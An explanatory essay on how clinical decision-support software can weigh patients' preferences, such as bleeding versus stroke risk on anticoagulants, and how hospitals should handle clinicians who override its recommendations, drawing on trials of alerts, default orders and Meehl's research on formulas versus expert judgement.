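Comparing several drugs with several side effects is hard to do in one's head. Software can combine the figures if someone tells it how much each outcome matters. *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study of this approach, in which 22 physicians (13 psychiatrists and nine primary care doctors) chose between five antidepressants for three invented patients. For each drug, the screen showed the chance of remission (recovery from the depression)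 and the chances of weight gain, sexual dysfunction and fatigue. The researchers made up plausible figures, so the study tested the display and not a prediction model.

One of the patients, Emma, worries about sexual dysfunction and weight gain. She has a 46% chance of remission and a 25% chance of sexual dysfunction on sertraline, compared with 39% and 5% on bupropion. If 100 patients like her took sertraline instead of bupropion, seven more would reach remission and 20 more would have sexual dysfunction. Ignoring other side effects, bupropion is the better drug for anyone who considers sexual dysfunction more than 35% (7/20) as bad as a missed remission.

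Each physician saw all three patients, each with a different weighting scheme, and chose a drug before and after using the software.

- **Probabilities alone.** Charts compared the drugs on each outcome, and the physician did the weighing.
- **Expert weights.** Three senior psychiatrists had agreed on weights for each patient, and the software ranked the drugs accordingly.
- **Clinician weights.** The software ranked the drugs in the same way, but the physician set the weights with sliders and the ranking changed immediately.

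In both ranked schemes, a drug's score was a weighted average:

score = (w₁ × v₁ + w₂ × v₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Here v₁ is the drug's predicted result on the first outcome, converted to a common scale, and w₁ is the weight on that outcome. Dividing by the total weight keeps the scores in a fixed range but doesn't change how the drugs rank, because every drug's score is divided by the same number.

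Physicians rated the usefulness of the sliders at 4.18 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.41 for expert weights and 3.27 for probabilities alone, and both differences were significant. They also changed their first choice most often with the sliders (33.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% with expert weights and 26.3% with probabilities alone). But only 56 of the 66 cases had a recorded first choice, and the percentages fit 6 changes out of 18, 3 out of 19 and 5 out of 19. A difference of three decisions could easily be chance. The study also didn't measure whether the changed choices were better.

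Kleinerman and colleagues think the physicians liked the sliders because bare probabilities left them with too much mental arithmetic, while fixed weights replaced a judgement that specialists regard as theirs. Only three participants gave interviews. One said that weighing outcomes is "precisely the clinical work that psychiatrists should be doing", but a primary care doctor liked the expert weights because the result "felt like magic", and wondered what the point of AI was if physicians had to set the weights.

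### From the clinician's weights to the patient's

Patients did not use the sliders themselves. Emma's physicians read that she was worried about sexual dysfunction, but she couldn't tell them how much remission she would give up to avoid it, so each of them had to choose a number for her. One participant objected that expert weights "are no substitute for engaging patients in their own care", and the same is true of a doctor's weights if the doctor hasn't asked the patient. In the Japanese experiment on anticoagulants, physicians and patients weighed strokes and bleeds differently, so doctors who set the slider by their own judgment can replace the committee's values with their own rather than the patient's.

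Even a doctor who asks can get the number wrong. On a slider from 0 to 10, the woman might rate the importance of avoiding a bleed as 8 and a stroke as 9, because both sound terrible. Software that took those numbers literally would treat a bleed as 8/9 as bad as a stroke and rank the anticoagulant first. It would be better to ask her directly whether she would accept one extra major bleed to avoid one stroke, or to avoid two.

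Suppose she answers carefully, and a bleed turns out to be twice as bad as a stroke for her. The software now compares three options. The figures for the drug are the same as before, and those for the device that closes off part of the heart are invented. For each option, the software adds up strokes and bleeds, with bleeds multiplied by the weight w:

total harm = strokes + w × major bleeds

The lowest total is best.

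| Per 100 patients a year | Strokes | Major bleeds | Total at w = 1/3 (the man) | Total at w = 1.2 (the hospital) | Total at w = 2 (the woman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticoagulant | 1.2 | 2.0 | **1.87** | **3.60** | 5.20 |
| Device | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.47 | 3.68 | **4.80** |
| No treatment | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.33 | 4.20 | 5.00 |

The anticoagulant ranks first under the man's weighting and the hospital's. Under the woman's weighting, the device ranks first and the anticoagulant last. When the only choices were the drug or no treatment, she was slightly better off with no treatment. The device suits her better than either, but she can find it with the slider only because someone included it among the options.

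The table still omits the burden of the procedure itself, which she may care about. Every patient who gets the device has to go through the procedure, whereas only a few have strokes or bleeds, so leaving out even a small burden can easily distort the ranking. The device beats no treatment by 0.2 strokes per 100 patients a year, or 0.002 per patient. If she thinks the procedure is even 1/500 as bad as a stroke, that cancels the first year's advantage. Over ten years, if the risks stayed the same, the procedure would have to be about 1/50 as bad as a stroke to cancel the advantage.

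Adding up harms also assumes that each extra bleed matters as much as the last. Kleinerman and colleagues acknowledge that patients' preferences may involve cut-offs or interactions that a weighted sum can't express. The woman might accept any treatment with a bleeding risk below 1.5% and refuse any with a higher risk. In that case, a button that removes treatments above that limit from the list would work better for her than a slider.

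### Scores that start a conversation

A system can also use a risk score only to identify when clinician and patient should talk. Manz and colleagues tested this with cancer clinicians in a randomised trial published in 2020. An algorithm estimated which patients were at high risk of dying within six months, and messages prompted their clinicians to have a serious-illness conversation with them. In these conversations, patients talk about their goals, their fears and what matters most to them if time is short. Clinicians recorded more of these conversations once the prompts began.

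The prompt fits this decision well because a high risk of death doesn't determine which treatment to choose. One patient may want to stop chemotherapy, and another may want to continue until a grandchild is born. But counting conversations doesn't measure whether patients then received the care they asked for, and a clinician can tick the box after a very short talk.

American cholesterol guidelines combine treatment thresholds with a conversation about the patient's options. The 2026 edition, published in March, uses the PREVENT equations to estimate a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years. *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* (Khan and Eaton, 2026) summarises the advice for people without known heart disease. At a risk of 3% to just under 5%, a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, is an option after a discussion between clinician and patient. At 5% or more,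 the guidelines advise starting one. Below 3%, they emphasise a healthy lifestyle, although a statin is reasonable for some people with high cholesterol or a high 30-year risk.

The guideline's method is called "calculate, personalize, reclassify", and the American College of Cardiology's *Lower Sooner* (2026) presents it as the way to approach a patient with cardiovascular risk factors. "Personalize" means adding risk factors that the equations omit, such as a family history of early heart disease. "Reclassify" means using a heart scan to refine the risk estimate when the decision is uncertain. Both steps improve the estimate, but neither covers the patient's wishes, such as whether they mind taking a pill every day for 30 years.

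The guideline text in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026) includes a separate recommendation that clinicians and patients discuss the risk, the expected benefit of treatment, possible harms, costs and the patient's preferences. The recommendation is class 1, the strongest kind, though it rests on non-randomised studies. The accompanying checklist also tells the clinician to recommend a statin as the first drug, so the discussion isn't meant to be neutral.

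A system built from a summary of the guidance can omit the conversation with the patient. The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* puts a discussion before treatment at risks of 5% to just under 10% as well. But the summary table in Khan and Eaton's handout includes a discussion only for the 3% to 5% band, and for the next band lists only starting a statin. An order screen copied from that table would omit the discussion for everyone in the higher band.

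Changing the equations can also move a patient from one band to another, even if nothing about the patient has changed. PREVENT estimates tend to be 40% to 50% lower than those from the equations it replaced, according to Guideline Central. A man whose old estimate was 8% would now get one of about 4% to 4.8%, which is in the band where the guideline's table calls for a discussion. The guideline lowered its thresholds along with the new equations, but a hospital that updated only one of them would give many patients the wrong advice.

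### What if the patient's preferences change?

Ranking treatments by the woman's view of bleeding may seem pointless if that view depends on her mood or on whom she talked to last. Direct evidence on how stable such preferences are is hard to find. In *How Much Decision Power Should (A)I Have?* (Kim, Vegt and colleagues, 2024), 12 women who had recently been pregnant went through an interactive story about a risky pregnancy and were interviewed about their choices, and 15 more responded online. The women could use imaginary software that made predictions, recommended an option or made the decision itself. How much they wanted to leave to the software varied between people and situations and could change over time. These preferences were about the role of AI rather than treatments, so they are only indirect evidence that a weight like w would drift.

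Experience of a treatment can give patients good reason to change their preferences. Farmer and colleagues found that users wanted PREDICT Breast to estimate the effect of stopping a treatment, because side effects are often unpleasant enough to make patients reconsider. Someone who has lived with a side effect for six months knows more about it than she did when she chose the drug. The system should therefore record the date of her weights, and the clinician should discuss them with her again at each review. Using the hospital's 1.2 instead would not solve the problem, because that figure would stay the same when her preferences changed.

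The software can also show how much her weight, w, would have to change to alter the ranking. In the example, the device comes first for any w between 1.33 and 2.5. If her answers on different days range from 1.5 to 2.3, the device comes first whichever answer she gives. If they range from 1 to 3, any of the three options could come first, and displaying one as the winner would be misleading. In that case it makes sense to favour a choice she can reverse, such as a tablet she can stop taking, over a heart procedure that can't easily be undone.

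### Framing and the HeartMate 3 calculator

How a screen presents the options can shift what patients prefer, and designers may want it to. *A multi-site study of clinician perspectives* (Dexter, Kostick-Quenet and Blumenthal-Barby, 2025) followed a risk calculator for five years as six US hospitals developed and adopted it. The calculator is for people with advanced heart failure who are considering the HeartMate 3, an implanted heart pump. It uses grids of icons to show a patient's chances of surviving one and two years with and without the pump. The researchers held 76 interviews with 20 cardiologists and 14 nurse coordinators between 2020 and 2024.

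An early version gave the chance of dying. Physicians asked for the chance of surviving instead, and wanted survival without the pump shown first so that patients would see the figure improve with it. Some wanted red, yellow and green for high, medium and low risk, while others worried that patients would read red as "danger" or "stop". The physicians also disagreed about their own role. One wanted patients to learn that even a very hard recovery was "well worth the benefit", whereas another made a point of rarely recommending the pump, because living longer with it can bring serious complications.

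The physicians framed the pump more positively because they believed that other cardiologists put patients off by dwelling on its risks. Dexter and colleagues accept that a slight lean in its favour may be justified if patients arrive with an overly negative view. But that argument depends on knowing what a particular patient believes, and a patient whose view is too positive sees the same screen. The study included no interviews with patients, so it can't show how they took the message. The team had considered a randomised trial, but the physicians thought it would be unethical to withhold personal estimates from some patients.

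Every display frames the facts in some way, including one that puts a red "high" beside a pre-filled order, but designers can show the same facts in more than one way. For the woman with atrial fibrillation, the drug's effect can be described in three ways: it cuts the risk of stroke by 60%, it cuts the risk from 3% to 1.2%, or it raises the number of patients out of 1,000 who get through the year without a stroke from 970 to 988. Clinicians who follow the cholesterol guideline's checklist likewise explain risk in both absolute and relative terms. If she wants the drug after hearing the first version but refuses it after the third, she hasn't yet settled on a preference, and she and her doctor should talk more before anyone sets a slider.

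### Does the clinic have time for this?

Chest Pain Choice added only 1.3 minutes to the average conversation, but study coordinators had already collected the data, calculated the risk and picked out the right sheet for the clinician. A hospital without coordinators would need software to do that work, or using the tool would take more time.

In the HeartMate 3 study, one physician asked, "Do I sleep for two hours a day or do I do risk models?" Most physicians at first wanted to give patients the figures themselves, but over time they passed the job to nurse coordinators. The coordinators already held long teaching sessions with patients, and one said that the calculator added two or three minutes. At one hospital, however, a coordinator declined because she thought that sharing personal survival estimates was outside her role, and use of the tool there stopped.

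Physicians took about six minutes per case with the antidepressant sliders, slightly less than with charts that had no ranking, though the difference wasn't significant. No patient was present, and discussing what each side effect would mean to her would take longer. Because time is limited, the system could save the longer conversation for patients whose best option depends on the answer. For a patient with a stroke risk of 10% a year, the choice between taking the anticoagulant and taking nothing would be clear under almost any plausible weighting of benefits and harms, so the doctor could use that time with a patient whose risk is 3%.

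### Clinicians who misreport preferences

A clinician may record what he or she assumes the patient wants, in good faith or because it justifies a decision already made. The recordings from the chest pain trial suggest this could easily happen. With usual care, patient involvement scored 7.9 out of 100, and many clinicians would therefore have had little evidence of the patient's preferences if asked to enter them. Even with the decision aid, the score was only 18.3.

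One remedy is to ask the patient directly. Dullabh, Zott and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, include preferences among the data patients can supply themselves, such as through questionnaires. They also warn that people with little experience of using technology or finding health information online may find such tools difficult and feel less in control as a result. A hospital that relied on an online form would hear mostly from confident users, so someone has to ask everyone else the same questions aloud.

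The system should also show who set each weight and let the patient check it. If the doctor enters a 2 because of what happened to the woman's sister, the system can turn that number into a sentence for the doctor to read to her: "For you, one major bleed is as bad as two strokes." She may agree, or she may explain that she meant a bleed like her sister's, which nearly killed her, and not one that could be treated with a night in hospital.

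## How should the software handle a clinician who chooses differently?

The woman with atrial fibrillation and her doctor have decided against the anticoagulant and will review the decision in six months. The prescription is still on the doctor's screen, ready to sign, and the hospital's software settings determine what the doctor has to do about it.

| Mechanism | What a departure takes | When that effort is justified |
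|---|---|---|
| Passive display | Nothing | The best choice varies between patients, or overlooking the advice does little harm |
| Soft stop | Closing a window | Doctors often overlook the problem, and a glance is enough to judge it |
| Soft stop with a reason | Closing a window and giving a reason | Somebody will read the reasons and act on them |
| Second sign-off | Getting a pharmacist or colleague to agree | A mistake would be grave, and the colleague can answer in time |
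| Hard stop | Changing the plan or going outside the software | Almost no patient should ever get the blocked order |
| Default order | Noticing the order and cancelling it | Most patients benefit, and each can still refuse before anything happens |

The effort the software requires should match the harm it can prevent. By the hospital's weighting, leaving 100 patients like the woman without the drug for a year does harm equivalent to 0.6 strokes. That may justify a reminder, but hardly 100 phone calls to a pharmacist. A hard stop makes even less sense here. Because the doctor wants to leave a drug out, the software would have to keep the record open until the doctor signed the prescription, and the woman could still decline to take the tablets.

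In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) estimate that a clinician looking after 200 patients with long-term illnesses could get 400 to 600 recommendations a week. At 500 a week, typing a reason for each decision would take 83 minutes if each reason took ten seconds. If the software asks for a reason only when the clinician departs from a recommendation, and that happens one time in five, the total falls to 17 minutes, but agreeing is then always quicker than disagreeing.

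### A hard stop that delayed treatment

Clinicians can easily ignore soft stops. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, attributed the modest results of earlier drug interaction alerts to prescribers' low response. The same research group tested a hard stop, which is harder to ignore, on orders for warfarin, an older anticoagulant. Patients who take warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania phoned clinicians who ordered both, but some clinicians kept prescribing the combination.

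*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial. From August 2006, the researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals to a new alert or to the usual phone calls. The alert blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past it by phoning the pharmacist, which made it a "nearly" hard stop. They could also enter that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia, but they did this for only seven alerts.

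The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57%). In the control group, they did so on 20 of the 148 occasions (14%) when the alert would have appeared. After adjustment, the odds of reordering were 88% lower with the alert. The alert's effect was greatest in the first three months, then steadily declined.

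The alert also led to four treatment delays. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it preventively. Two others waited one day and three days for warfarin. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the ethics board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial early. Before the trial, the same board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether a control group without it was ethical.

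The 194 alerts concerned only 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a delay. The trial doesn't show whether the alert prevented enough bleeding to justify the delays. It counted an alert as successful if the doctor didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes, which is a poor guide because it includes doctors who gave up on a drug the patient needed. The alert's wording may have contributed to the delays, because it had directions for a patient who urgently needed the antibiotic, but its only instruction for a doctor ordering warfarin was to stop the antibiotic.

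In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom advises using such alerts "extremely judiciously". His example of a suitable case is an order of isotretinoin for a pregnant woman, since the drug can cause birth defects. That fits the rule in the table, because it is hard to think of a pregnant patient who should get the drug. The warfarin alert, by contrast, blocked a combination that some patients needed.

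### Default orders

Software can place a default order without interrupting anyone. Courtright and colleagues (2024) tested default orders for palliative care consultations at 11 US hospitals. Palliative care aims to relieve the symptoms and stress of serious illness. The patients were 65 or older and had advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. Each hospital started with usual care, in which clinicians ordered a consultation if they wanted one. The hospitals then switched, in random order, to software that ordered one automatically. The main analysis covered 24,065 patients who stayed at least three days.

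With the default, 43.9% of patients had a consultation, compared with 16.6% under usual care, and they had it about a day earlier. More patients left hospital with do-not-resuscitate orders (adjusted odds ratio 1.40), and more went to a hospice (1.30). Length of stay, the main outcome, didn't change. HealthDay's *'Default' Orders for Palliative Care Speed Relief for Hospital Patients in Pain* suggests that staff shortages may be why many patients still had no consultation. It also reports that stays were almost 10% shorter among patients who had a consultation because of the default. That is weaker evidence than the main comparison, which included all patients.

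According to Penn Medicine's *Scalable strategy increases inpatient palliative care*, clinicians cancelled fewer than 10% of the default orders. The National Institute on Aging, which helped fund the trial, concluded that clinicians are likely to find the opt-out process acceptable. That may be true, but clinicians who didn't notice an order would also have left it in place.

Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, combined a risk score with a default referral. Their software scored patients with advanced lung cancer or certain digestive cancers at 15 clinics in Tennessee, and staff checked the records of those it selected. At seven of the clinics, the patient's clinician received a message explaining the referral and had 48 hours to opt out, preferably with a reason. If the clinician did not opt out, a nurse phoned the patient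 and offered a visit.

Clinicians opted out for 31 of 296 patients, most often because they thought the patient's symptoms weren't severe enough. Of the other 265 patients, 166 agreed to a visit. Overall, 130 of the 296 (43.9%) had a visit within 12 weeks, compared with 8.3% at the clinics without the default. Among patients who died, 6.5% had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% at the other clinics, but these percentages represent only 6 and 14 people. Patients' ratings of their quality of life didn't differ significantly.

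Clinicians stopped about 10% of the referrals, while 37% of the patients who could have had a visit didn't agree to one. Without the nurse's phone call, the clinic would have booked visits for many people who didn't want them. A default is easier to defend when the patient gets a separate chance to refuse and when it leads only to a conversation. The woman's pre-filled prescription is a milder default because it needs the doctor's signature, but nobody phones her before the pharmacy dispenses the drug.

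Software can also require a choice without preselecting an option. *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge* (2023), the registry entry for a trial at six University of Pennsylvania hospitals, describes a prompt for patients at high risk of dying within six months. The prompt steers clinicians towards either giving palliative care themselves or calling in specialists, so it still favours palliative care. A neutral version for the woman would list the anticoagulant, the heart device and no treatment, with none ticked.

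### What an override rate can show

Singh and colleagues cite a systematic review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. Such rates alone can't establish that the alerts are useless or that doctors are careless, though people often quote them as proof.

Suppose an alert interrupts 100 orders, ten of them dangerous, at each of two hospitals. At one hospital, doctors change the ten dangerous orders and override the other 90 alerts. At the other, they change ten harmless orders and let all the dangerous ones through. Both hospitals have an override rate of 90%, so the rate doesn't show whether doctors changed the right orders. A low rate can be just as misleading. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations because she accepts nearly everything, so her agreement is almost no evidence that the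 advice is good.

The rate also depends on what the hospital counts. In the warfarin trial, clinicians triggered nearly four alerts per patient, so a few difficult cases could contribute many overrides. If the woman's doctor signs the prescription to clear the screen and then tells her not to collect it, the software records an acceptance.

The hospital can learn from an override only if it finds out what led to it. In the woman's case, the same click could have at least four explanations.

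| Explanation | What might have happened | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|
| Bad alert | Someone entered atrial fibrillation in her record by mistake | Correct the record, and check whether the software often relies on such entries |
| Justified exception | She has a bleeding ulcer that her doctor found this morning | Accept the departure and add the ulcer to the record |
| Patient's refusal | She knows the figures and would rather risk a stroke than a bleed | Respect her choice and ask again later |
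| Mistake | Her doctor believes that her blood pressure tablets make an anticoagulant unnecessary | Discuss it with the doctor |

An alert that is wrong for one patient in 1,000 will lead to a few justified overrides. If it is wrong for half of patients, the hospital should change the alert. Reviewers therefore need to look at many overrides together as well as at each case individually.

### A common list of reasons

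Hospitals word their lists of override reasons differently, so the lists are hard to compare. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024) sort the reasons into six groups in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations*, a report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). They found reasons in 30 articles and collected 150 more from three health systems and three software suppliers. "PC CDS" means patient-centred clinical decision support, which either clinicians or patients can use.

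| Group | Reasons from existing systems | How it might apply to the woman |
|---|---|---|
| The advice doesn't apply to the patient | "Already under specialist care" | A heart specialist is already managing her treatment |
| It comes at the wrong time or goes to the wrong person | "I have not yet seen the patient" | Her kidney test is due tomorrow |
| The user disagrees with the evidence | "Physician objection to guidelines" | Her doctor follows a newer guideline |
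| The user is concerned about health outcomes | "Potential side effects" | Her recent falls make a serious bleed more likely |
| It conflicts with the patient's preferences or values | "Anxiety/fear" | She dreads a bleed like her sister's |
| It isn't convenient or feasible | "Cost concerns" | She can't afford the drug |

Most of the reasons Boxwala and colleagues found gave the clinician's point of view. Entries about the patient were usually no more specific than "patient declined", so the researchers turned to studies of why patients don't follow medical advice. Their group for preferences and values covers fear of discomfort, unwillingness to change a habit, a belief that the change is unnecessary, and cultural or religious objections. Feasibility covers patients' practical difficulties, such as having no one to help at home, not understanding the instructions, or being unable to pay.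 In one of the report's examples, a patient with atrial fibrillation takes warfarin because a newer anticoagulant costs too much.

The taxonomy keeps "patient refuses/declines (no context given)" outside its six groups to mark it as a poor option. Existing software often includes this option, but it doesn't tell anyone what to do next. If the patient refused because of the price, her doctor could offer a cheaper drug. If she misunderstood something, the doctor would need to explain it. If she had thought it over and preferred not to take the drug, the doctor would only need to set a date to ask again.

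Even this list has no option that exactly fits a patient who understands both risks and weighs them differently from the hospital. "Fears discomfort" is the closest match for the woman, but it misrepresents a considered trade-off as fear. Her doctor could also choose "benefits outweigh risks" from the health outcomes group, but the log wouldn't show that the judgement was hers.

Boxwala and colleagues intended the categories for analysing overrides afterwards and consider them too general to display on a screen. The taxonomy hasn't been formally validated, and they acknowledge that it may miss some of patients' reasons. The categories also can't show why an alert went wrong. For example, a doctor may enter that a patient can't safely take a drug, but only a separate investigation would reveal that the software missed this because the record was incomplete.

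### An asthma tool that clinicians could disregard

Clinicians may also be unsure whether they are allowed to disagree. *Promoting the implementation of clinical decision support systems in primary care* (Morton, Santillo and colleagues, 2025) examines software for asthma check-ups in Britain. The clinician enters the patient's symptoms, recent asthma attacks and the result of a breath test for inflamed airways. The software then recommends a next step, such as raising or lowering the dose of an inhaled steroid.

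The researchers interviewed 23 clinicians, mostly nurses. Sixteen tried the software or its training materials with invented patients, and seven had used it in real check-ups. The developers meant the output as advice, but one nurse found it "interesting being told what to do by a tool". A research nurse who had disagreed with a recommendation "wasn't really quite sure how to go about that" and wanted somewhere to note why. An asthma nurse with about 20 years' experience also did not follow the advice and felt no need to explain.

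Morton and colleagues then added a text box and explained that if the clinician and patient decided the recommendation wasn't right, they could record the reason there. This gave clinicians permission to disagree and mentioned that the patient could too.

They also added the reasoning behind each recommendation. One clinician had rejected advice to increase a patient's medication because the patient felt well, and concluded that the breath test must be wrong. The rejection could have been justified, but it could also have been a mistake, because a patient who feels well can still have inflamed airways. The revised text now explains this when the symptoms and the test seem to disagree. Clinicians can still reject the advice, but they have less reason to think the software overlooked the patient's symptoms.

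Morton and colleagues recognise that emphasising choice could weaken good advice where clinicians most need it. Some clinicians were reluctant to reduce a stable patient's medication, and a text box makes it easier to leave it unchanged. The study didn't measure whether the changes affected prescribing, so it can't show how often this happens. They suggest guidance on when an override is acceptable, which seems better than hiding the option.

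### An override screen for the woman's doctor

The trials and interviews suggest a screen that lets the doctor act first and explain afterwards. For the woman, it could work like this:

1. **Choose an order.** "Start anticoagulant", "refer for heart device" and "no anticoagulant now" appear side by side, with none selected. Each takes one click.
2. **Check the figures.** The screen shows her yearly risks of a stroke and a major bleed under each option.
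3. **Pick a reason.** The choices are "patient prefers to avoid bleeding", "patient has another reason", "risk differs from the record", "waiting for a result", "recommendation seems wrong" and "other".
4. **Add a note, if useful.** The doctor might type: "Sister nearly died of a bleed on this drug. Understands the figures."
5. **Set a review date.** The screen suggests six months, and the doctor can change it.

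The order takes effect after the first step, so a missing reason can't delay treatment. Doctors who choose the anticoagulant see the same figures and can record the patient's preference in the same way. If only doctors who rejected the recommendation had to explain their choice, a tired doctor could save time by accepting it.

The software should act on the reason the clinician gives. "Recommendation seems wrong" goes to the people who maintain the software, while "risk differs from the record" opens the relevant part of the record for correction. "Patient prefers to avoid bleeding" requires no approval and stops the reminder until the review date, unless something important happens, such as a stroke or a new diagnosis. Some systems in the AHRQ report already let clinicians postpone a recommendation for a week, a month or a year.

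A doctor in a hurry may pick whichever reason on a short list is quickest to select. The hospital could check for this by comparing a sample of entries with the clinical notes, or by asking patients whether the recorded reason matches their own. It should drop any reason that never leads to action, since doctors would be spending time recording something nobody uses.

### Training software on overrides

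Singh and colleagues want to use overrides to train the software. Developers already improve language models by having people compare two answers and training the model towards the ones they prefer. A doctor who rejects one treatment and orders another has made a similar comparison. Changing only part of a recommendation gives the software even more information. If the doctor prescribes the recommended drug at half the dose, the advice was nearly right, and the change shows that the dose was too high.

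Their model gives each treatment a value R, which depends on the patient's condition and on how the organisation gets paid. The probability that a clinician prefers treatment a to the recommendation r is:

P(a preferred to r) = σ(β × [R(a) − R(r)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and gives 0.5 when the treatments are equally good. The factor β is how reliably the clinician picks the better one. If a is worth one point more than r, a clinician with a β of 1 prefers it 73% of the time, and one with a β of 0.3 only 57% of the time. Singh and colleagues calculate β from κ, an estimate of the clinician's skill in that field on a scale from 0 to 1:

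β = β₀ + β₁ × κ

The adjustment is meant to protect good advice that many clinicians find difficult to follow. If the software recommends a heart failure drug, 35 of 50 clinicians might refer the patient to a specialist because they have never started anyone on it. Software that counted all votes equally would then stop recommending the drug, which Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. In a simplified count with invented settings, the 35 have a κ of 0.2 and the 15 who accept the advice have a κ of 0.9. If β₀ is 0.1 and β₁ is 1, the weighted vote is 15 to 10.5 in favour of the drug. If β₀ is 1 and β₁ is 0.5, the vote is 38.5 to 21.75 against it. Whether the software keeps the recommendation after the same overrides therefore depends on how much weight the developers give to skill.

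The software rates clinicians as more skilled when it can predict their choices well, then gives more weight to the choices of those it rates as skilled. Singh and colleagues recognize that this loop could make the model reproduce a bias the clinicians share. They would check the finished model against patients' outcomes and reject it if the treatments it ranks higher are associated with worse results. But hospital records don't show what would have happened under the other treatment, and patients who switch insurers may drop out of the data.

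They also divide overrides into five types, according to whether the clinician:

- knew something that the software didn't
- disagreed with its judgement
- lacked time or staff
- had to follow a local protocol
- lacked the skill or confidence to carry out the advice

Clinicians don't label their overrides by type, so the software has to infer the type from patterns and from any reasons they enter. There is no separate type for a patient's refusal. The woman's refusal would fit best under overrides based on information the software didn't have, and what the software learns from it depends on whether it records her preference. If it does, it can learn that the anticoagulant is less suitable for people who dread a bleed. If it doesn't, it may learn to stop recommending the drug for 71-year-old women with high blood pressure, including those who dread a stroke. If the check against outcomes counted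 strokes but not how much she minds a bleed, it would add to the problem by treating her choice as an error.

Overrides can reflect habits and prejudice as well as judgement. If skilled clinicians share a bad habit, giving their overrides more weight reinforces it. If they override a recommendation more often for minority patients without a clinical reason, the software could learn to treat those patients differently. Singh and colleagues say the model still needs a fairness constraint before large-scale use. A tired doctor at the end of a shift may also dismiss advice without reading it.

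Some errors would also be hard to discover later, because once the software stops showing a recommendation, nobody can accept or override it, and there will be no new data for checking whether dropping it was a mistake. Singh and colleagues suggest showing such recommendations again occasionally and comparing the software's advice with guidelines. The proposal came from work on a single platform, and they haven't yet published tests of its predictions.

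They would also show supervisors a dashboard of each clinician's estimated skill, to identify who needs training or support. Supervisors could also use the dashboard to police staff, and doctors who fear that will have an incentive to sign the recommended order or enter whichever reason looks safest. That would distort the data the software learns from. The dashboard could also be unfair to a doctor who asks patients what they want. If more of that doctor's patients refuse treatment and the software doesn't record why, it will predict the doctor's choices poorly and lower the skill estimate. A hospital that wants clinicians to give honest reasons should keep those reasons out of staff appraisals and remove clinicians' names before using them to train the software.

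## Are patients better off when clinicians follow the score or depart from it?

An override screen like the one described for the woman's doctor makes it easy to leave out the anticoagulant. Such a screen helps patients only if clinicians' departures from the score do more good than harm overall. There is a strong case that they don't. Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas for about seventy years, and the experts have rarely been more accurate.

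### Clinical and statistical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl started this line of research with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, an expert forms a judgement from the facts about a person, while in statistical prediction a formula combines those facts the same way every time. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two on questions such as who would break parole or recover from a psychosis. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

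Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) repeated the comparison with 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were in 6% to 16%. In the rest, accuracy was similar. The experts' profession and experience made little difference. Formulas therefore rarely did much worse than experts, and they cost much less to run.

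One reason is that a formula always reaches the same conclusion from the same facts, while a doctor may not. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg studied 29 psychologists who had judged from a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements. The formula was usually a little more accurate than the psychologist it was based on, because it applied that person's reasoning consistently.

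But these studies compared predictions, not choices among treatments. They don't show that the woman should take the drug, though they do give her doctor a good reason to use the software's 3% instead of guessing her stroke risk.

### The broken-leg exception

Meehl accepted that an expert should sometimes overrule a formula. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the 90%, even though the formula has no data on professors with broken legs.

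*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) argues that experts see too many exceptions to a formula's predictions. It cites an experiment by Leli and Filskov on detecting progressive brain damage from test results. A formula classified 83% of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians classified 58% correctly on their own and 75% when they could see the formula's answer. Seeing the answer helped them, but they would have done better by always following it.

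Suppose a formula makes the right yes-or-no prediction for 80 of 100 patients, and a clinician reverses its prediction for ten. If the clinician picks those ten at random, on average eight reversals replace a right answer with a wrong one and two do the opposite, so accuracy falls from 80% to 74%. To improve on the formula's accuracy, the clinician must pick patients for whom it is wrong more than half the time, even though it is wrong for only a fifth of patients overall.

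A broken leg easily passes that test because anyone can verify it and it almost settles the question. A bleeding ulcer the doctor found this morning is similar. A vague impression that the woman looks frail is a much weaker reason for an exception, unless the doctor can say which risk it changes and by roughly how much.

Her dread of bleeding has no effect on her chance of a stroke, so it isn't a broken leg. A doctor who respects it accepts the 3% but disagrees with the hospital about how bad a bleed is. Research on predictive accuracy can't show whether the doctor or the hospital is right about that.

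### Anticoagulants for 113,000 veterans

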